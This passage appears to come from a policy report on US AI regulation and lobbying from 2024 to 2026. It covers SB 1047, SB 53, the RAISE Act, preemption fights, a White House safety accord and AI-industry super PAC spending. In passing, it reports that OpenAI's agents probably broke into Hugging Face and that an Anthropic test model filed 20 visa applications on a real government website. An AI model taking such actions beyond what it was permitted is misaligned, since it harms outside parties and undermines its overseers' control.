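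Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, so hardly any would have had duties under the bill. But many build on Meta's free models, and Meta warned that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be liable for what others did with them. As concessions, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on altering a model responsible for the altered version. Both companies still opposed the bill.

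Anthropic obtained the most. On 23 July its policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic offered its support if legislators stopped prescribing precautions in advance and relied on deterrence, under which developers would choose their own precautions and answer for them if a catastrophe happened.

Wicks's committee amended the bill on 15 August. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's request was dated three weeks before the matching change, and Wiener, the bill's author, said that the amendments took the company's concerns into account. This makes it one of the best-documented cases of a company changing an American AI bill.

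Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), some of the abolished division's powers went to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for the private auditors. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it still objected to the agency's role. The company already published a safety policy much like the plans the bill would require, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one.

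| Who | Main request | Change obtained | Position on the final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Penalties after harm, no new regulator | No Frontier Model Division, fewer lawsuits before harm | Cautious support |
| Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | No liability for other people's changes to open models | Narrower shutdown duty, liability for whoever makes large changes | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Leave frontier safety to the federal government | None | Opposed |
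| Musk | None | None | Support |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI could claim that this was consistent with Altman's request to the Senate for federal oversight fifteen months earlier. But no federal law was expected soon, so opposing the only bill close to passing meant, in practice, preferring no rules. Google also opposed the bill. Musk wrote on 26 August that California "should probably" pass it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

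Some of the opposition most useful to the industry came from Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represented part of Silicon Valley. In a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to now that this one was advancing. She thought it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Critics who consider talk of extinction a distraction make the same argument, but here it helped companies that wanted no bill. After the August amendments, another letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

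The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He argued, The Hill reported, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill might curtail innovation. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes. Google and Mistral made a similar argument in Brussels for regulating uses.

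His point about small models is reasonable, since training cost is a crude measure of danger. But a law that met this objection would have applied to far more companies, including the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz claimed to be protecting. His message is therefore little evidence that he simply adopted the industry's case. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he wasn't against regulating AI in general.

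The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, noted in their joint statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were in California. They cited this to show how much the veto mattered to the rest of the world. Having so many AI companies in the state would also give a California governor reason to worry about driving them away, whether or not they lobbied. Lofgren and other prominent Democrats had made a veto easier for Newsom to defend within his own party.

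### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend something better. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047 and whose start-up counted Andreessen Horowitz among its investors. In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless favoured public safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, that January. He then added similar rules to the bill.

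New York's legislature was considering the RAISE Act. Its sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, later became the target of an industry-funded super PAC. Both bills lost provisions before they became law.

| Law | Earlier text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025: whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. July 2025: safety plans, incident reports and, from 2030, outside audits | Whistleblower protection, safety plans and incident reports, but no audits. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
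| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025: safety plans, outside audits, whistleblower protection and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office, but no audits or release ban. Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

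Technology companies had long fought compulsory audits as too burdensome, and legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The law doesn't go that far, but it lets the state accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. This looks like a partial success for OpenAI, though legislators might have written the same clause simply to avoid duplicate paperwork.

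New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025 with the release ban intact. Companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who proposed replacing most of the text with wording from California's law. She signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to the changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes gave the companies much of what they wanted, but also meant that the largest developers would face similar rules in both states.

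Illinois then adopted SB 315, which requires the safety audits that the other two states had dropped. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) identifies this requirement as the difference between the Illinois law and other states' rules on safety plans and incident reports. California returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with laws that set up a process for approving AI auditors. The industry's success against audits in 2025 therefore delayed state action on them by about a year.

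The White House had more success in Utah, where HB 286, the frontier AI bill it opposed, died in the state senate. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. A House committee had approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast, its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did him little harm with Utah Republicans. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

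### The ten-year moratorium

Companies that object to state AI laws can fight each bill or ask Congress to override them all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument", because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

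Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium, as did Steve Bannon, children's safety groups, trade unions and civil-liberties organisations. They had little in common, but each had some state law to defend. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against cloning musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the moratorium, but withdrew her support a day later.

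The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, but more than one senator had supported it. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, as did other supporters who saw no point in casting a losing vote. That autumn, Republican leaders in the House tried to add a similar clause to the annual defence bill, which also failed.

### Trump's order against state laws

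Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and told White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme once they had paid for their networks.

The order relied on these indirect methods because a president can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can explicitly override state law in a statute, or a court can infer a conflict from a federal statute. An executive order can direct government lawyers to argue that there is a conflict, but a judge has to agree. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, made this argument within days of the order.

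The Federal Trade Commission tried to establish a conflict between state AI laws and federal law. Its proposed statement of July 2026 describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's 2024 law was meant to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

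Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it, so the suits probably sped up a retreat that had begun without them. The episode still shows that a weak legal claim can be useful, because a state may change its law rather than pay to defend it.

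### The case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues that a company operating nationwide can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. States may define the same AI product differently, and small firms may leave a state where compliance costs too much. At a December 2026 panel that Keith reported on, Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

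CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so 94% of the benefit depends on the group's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

Schruers's argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's than for those on frontier models. California and New York require similar documents from a handful of very large companies, which can afford to file them twice. Hochul made the two laws more alike at the industry's urging, which weakened the complaint about a patchwork. A separate argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk is that an escaped AI model wouldn't stop at a state border, and even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle risks of that kind.

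Fiefia and Butler mainly object to removing state rules before adequate federal ones exist. Congress has discussed AI since 2023 without passing a general law, and states can at least try different approaches in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the December panel, referring to a proposed freeze on state laws. Companies also have a practical reason to prefer federal legislation, since they would have one bill to weaken or block instead of having to win repeatedly in the states. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

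### From a ceiling to a floor in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte, who had rejected licensing two years earlier, then worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the Great American AI Act. Their June discussion draft contained the three-year freeze. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court.

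In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

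The clause would have covered only three areas, but they make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do. The industry would have gained a limit on how strict states could make the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk. In exchange, developers would have had to accept federal audits, which California and New York had left out of their laws.

On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that changes the federal law from a ceiling to a floor, so it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a POLITICO report that her new version also adds audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Companies would still face much of the patchwork of state laws they object to. A floor might also cause new disputes over whether a state law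 that is strict on audits but lenient on reporting counts as more protective.

### The White House accord

The administration had meanwhile begun to take frontier risks more seriously, without accepting binding rules. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking agencies to design voluntary reviews of new models, less than two weeks after Sacks and Zuckerberg had reportedly dissuaded him from signing one. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

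Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August but didn't publish it straight away. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. In September a coalition asked for the text, arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Outsiders can't judge how much companies influenced the framework without reading it.

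The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and fits on one page. Trump presented it on 29 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face and 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

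The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

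Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no statute or regulation backs it, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still meet its commitments. The signatories are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings, which carry a legal risk because private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

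The FTC might still be able to enforce it indirectly. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a developer that advertised its compliance while skipping the audits could face such a case. The agency was already investigating several AI companies that autumn. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to win rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

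The signatories gave up little by joining the accord. Several already had safety teams and used outside evaluators, and they had faced mounting calls for regulation since the summer. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Safety groups could still use the accord later, because the heads of Google, Meta and OpenAI can no longer easily argue that outside audits are unworkable.

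On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a legal definition of it within 60 days. If a federal statute applied the term to every chatbot, the ban on superintelligence that FLI wants would become harder to explain and draft. There is no evidence that Trump intended this.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It was to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). At its first meeting, on 15 October, it set itself a 120-day deadline. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a study of AI's risks and that a working group would handle implementing the accord (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

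The task force soon went beyond the accord. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Clayton said the task force was considering compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). The administration had fought state laws on incident reporting but was now considering a similar requirement of its own. The visa applications are a likelier reason for this than lobbying.

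### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress meets in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, it is far less likely to preempt state laws, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

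These numbers favour anyone who wants to keep the status quo. Before the moratorium vote, the industry needed Congress to act against state laws. Now safety groups need Congress to act if they want federal duties, and if the industry fails to get preemption, it can at least expect Trump to block the strictest bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance to pass light federal rules instead.

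Republicans are less united than that suggests. In September, Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People familiar with the talks attributed them largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Voters may also have changed some minds. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, though, so some of these voters may have been concerned about electricity bills rather than rogue AI.

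The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, also revives the idea of something close to licensing. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. In most cases a developer could release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

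Democrats disagree about whether to license developers, make them liable for harm or give federal agencies the power to set standards. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill that would not preempt state law. She may also have to advance the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

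## Super PAC spending in the 2026 elections

Whether these bills pass depends partly on who sits in Congress, and people who had made their money in technology spent heavily to influence the 2026 elections. Most of the money for AI policy went through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding those laws. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

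### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main committee collects the money and passes most of it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. This division lets the network work in both parties' primaries. Voters could not tell from Think Big's name that its donors were also paying to elect Republicans. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres.

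The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Nearly all of it came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them.

In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs had disclosed little more than half that amount in donations. The total may have included pledges, and some of the money may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit for issue advertising, which doesn't have to name its donors. WIRED reported in May that this nonprofit was paying social-media influencers to present Chinese AI as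 a threat.

### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Public First calls for transparency from frontier AI developers and export controls on advanced chips. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, gives money to a bipartisan super PAC, a Democratic one and a Republican one.

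Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer. The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money to pay for staff and lobbying and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees also gave $3.15 million to the bipartisan super PAC, according to figures in Citation Needed's *Public First*.

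Super PACs must name their donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit, the public learns only the nonprofit's name. The nonprofit Public First Action supplied about three-quarters of the $20.7 million that its network's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, had raised by the end of September, and over 90% of the money for the Republican committee, Defending Our Values. Voters therefore learned less about who paid for Public First's advertising than about who paid for Leading the Future's.

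In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026), which advocates openness in election spending, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, were hiding whom they paid. Over 90% of their spending that year had gone to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). In June, American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $220,617 for text messages and other media supporting Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. It named the payee as Summit Ridge Media Group, at a mailbox in Reno, but did not identify the firm that made the advertisements.

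| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | Andreessen ($25 million), Horowitz ($25 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $20 million, to the nonprofit), Amodei ($1 million) |
| Committee for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
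| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Broader totals in the press | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own figures |

The network that spent more differs between the last two rows. The $37.3 million comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The $26.4 million is the sum of the December totals for the two party committees in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and its page *Defending Our Values PAC*. Both figures are based on official filings, which super PACs must make within a day or two of large payments for such advertising near an election. The broader totals, which nobody outside the networks can fully check, probably include issue advertising, spending on state races and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to one supporting Scott Wiener's run for Congress.

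### A method from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

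The advertisements seldom mention the donors' issue. Fortune (2024) observed that crypto's super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on battleground races in 2024 without mentioning crypto. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI groups doing the same in Texas, for instance in an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober that didn't mention AI. Few voters choose a candidate for his views on federal preemption, so an advertisement about a more popular issue wins more votes, and the candidate and his colleagues still know who paid for it.

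Fairshake also made sure that legislators noticed its power. After the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep him from returning to the Senate, but that he won.

### Smaller committees and much larger donors

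Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections, which cost far less to influence than a U.S. Senate race. An unofficial tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists one for Texas and one for Illinois, which have spent $1.9 million between them. It also lists two dormant committees: American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and another for California, with $20 million.

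Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter AI rules, started in June 2026 with the stated mission of countering groups like Leading the Future. It spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and a similar amount against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission supported. Both candidates lost. Innovation Council Action, a group friendly to President Trump, had promised a $100 million campaign for the industry, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending on federal elections.

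Some technology founders spent far more outside these networks. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, about seven times what the two AI networks together reported spending on federal candidates. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that roughly half of it went to supporting Republicans in Texas. Musk also makes cars and rockets and owns a social network, so it is unclear how much of his spending concerned AI.

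Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of it went to Leading the Future. Singh (2026) reported in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* that Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. He and his wife gave the same amount to Leading the Future. The White House sets much of American AI policy by executive order, so a gift to MAGA Inc. could plausibly do more for a donor than helping a few House candidates.

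### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, as its first target. In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, the Manhattan seat from which Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the Democratic primary effectively decides who represents it.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, 81% of its reported spending on candidates that year. Some accounts put the support at $13.2 million, an October figure that later filings raised.

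Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and his assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1%, according to HR NEWS (2026). A third candidate, Jack Schlossberg, had 11%. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had all endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Including that money, outside groups spent about $18 million opposing Bores or supporting Lasher, compared with $15 million supporting Bores.

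Each side has an explanation that suits it. Bores told Sledge that the attacks "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A critic of Leading the Future argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of the seat. The critic took the network's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused his defeat. But after weeks of bad publicity, the network might have kept quiet even if it believed its advertisements had worked.

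The effect of the $8 million is hard to isolate because it also drew spending in support of Bores. If Leading the Future had ignored him, Public First would probably have spent much less on him, and he might not have stood out as an assemblyman in a crowded race. He might also have won, since he lost by only about four points. Either way, the policy gain for the industry was small. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have replaced one vote for regulation with another. Bores's defeat did, however, keep someone out of Congress who knew how to write an AI law and wanted to write a federal one.

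Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given Think Big $500,000, said in October that he would not donate again. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future also began spending more cautiously. It had put $27.4 million into primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. By 26 October it had put only $7.4 million into general-election races, less than a third of it into competitive ones, though it still had $34 million. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies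 had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. Leading the Future gave a different but compatible reason, that money does more in primaries, where it can make little-known candidates familiar and shape their approach to AI.

### What 41 wins out of 48 measure

According to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress whom Leading the Future backed won (85%), as did 10 of the 17 whom Public First backed (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner at the time, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi. If both candidates won, the group's win rate would be almost 90%.

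A super PAC can achieve a win rate of about 90% without affecting any race. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats and eight in evenly matched races, and that 39 of the first group and four of the second would win without its help. Even if its spending changes no outcomes, it can advertise 43 victories in 48 races.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that AI and crypto committees had together been on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won about 92% of the time, but that rate depends heavily on which races are counted. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had backed losing candidates.

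Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Some of its riskier choices, including Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, lost. Its win rate also omits its most expensive campaign, against Bores, because Bloomberg counted only candidates the group supported. Public First's lower win rate is no better a measure, because it backed fewer candidates and put more than half of its reported spending into one difficult primary. Both networks supported Hern in Oklahoma, so his result would have moved both rates in the same direction.

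Spending on a safe seat can still make sense if the money arrives before the primary. In a strongly Republican district, the Republican nominee will almost certainly go to Congress, so the primary may be close even when the general election is not. Leading the Future claimed primary victories in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. In Illinois it spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. But Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, reported that the AI and crypto industries had mostly lost in that state.

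Public First's network spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. She narrowly beat a progressive challenger in March. The money could have decided the outcome, but so could anything else that moved a few votes. Public First also spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of that state's AI law.

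### How much the industry spent in South Carolina

Among candidates in competitive November races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator and first-time candidate who had taken over much of Lindsey Graham's campaign team. Published totals for the network's support range from just over $2 million to $5.2 million.

The lowest figure covers only American Mission. Bloomberg reported more than $4.1 million, and several outlets reported $4.8 million just after the election, counting both American Mission and Building the Future. By 22 November, Citation Needed reported $5.2 million. According to Transformer, Building the Future spent $2.51 million, which leaves about $2.7 million of that total for American Mission. The $5.2 million total is the best one because reports of the final days' spending were in by then. American Mission had earlier spent another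 $374,286 supporting Lindsey Graham in a separate campaign, according to Citation Needed.

Building the Future had reported no donations by the end of September and began advertising in mid-October, so South Carolinians could not have learned from its early filings who was paying for the advertisements. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026) explains that super PACs formed shortly before an election often don't have to name donors until after the vote.

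Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Graham got 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Help from a committee that existed to promote data centres may have made the nickname more damaging.

### Whether the threat deterred legislators

A super PAC can succeed without winning elections if it frightens people who already hold office. A legislator who sponsors an AI bill gains a little publicity but risks an $8 million campaign against her in her next primary, so she may decide to work on something else. One expensive defeat could deter hundreds of other legislators, and even unspent money can serve as a threat.

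Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had wanted to make an example of him. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing."

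These remarks show that people expected the spending to deter legislators. A legislator's admission that they dropped a bill because of it would be stronger evidence, but few would want to make one. A better test would compare legislators who faced a primary soon with those who didn't, and check whether the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after Leading the Future announced its fund.

The legislators who acted publicly on AI showed little sign of fearing the super PACs. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the month after Bores's defeat. A week after the election, Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, proposed compulsory government reviews of the most powerful models. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who had received $1.1 million in support from the network, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids". In Florida,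 Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who supported state AI rules after winning the governorship.

These cases suggest that the network's support didn't secure agreement, but they can't rule out deterrence, because bills that legislators were afraid to write don't appear in the record. Any deterrent effect has probably weakened since November. White argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage depended on legislators' fear of their dominance. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the AI industry's money.

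Leading the Future can also benefit from friendly legislators even if they are not a majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation that they need 60 votes in the Senate, and some of the safe incumbents the network backed may help deny them those votes.

### The swing to the Democrats and distrust of AI

Republicans lost across the country in 2026, including in places where AI committees spent nothing. MAGA Inc. spent $471 million and had almost no cash left at the end, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). Republicans lost most of Texas's statewide races despite Musk's money. A swing that large could have defeated Graham even without any AI-related spending.

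The two networks' shared losses support this explanation. Stan reports that in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans lost regardless of which network had backed them. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI regulation, the candidate backed by the network favoring stricter rules should have had the advantage.

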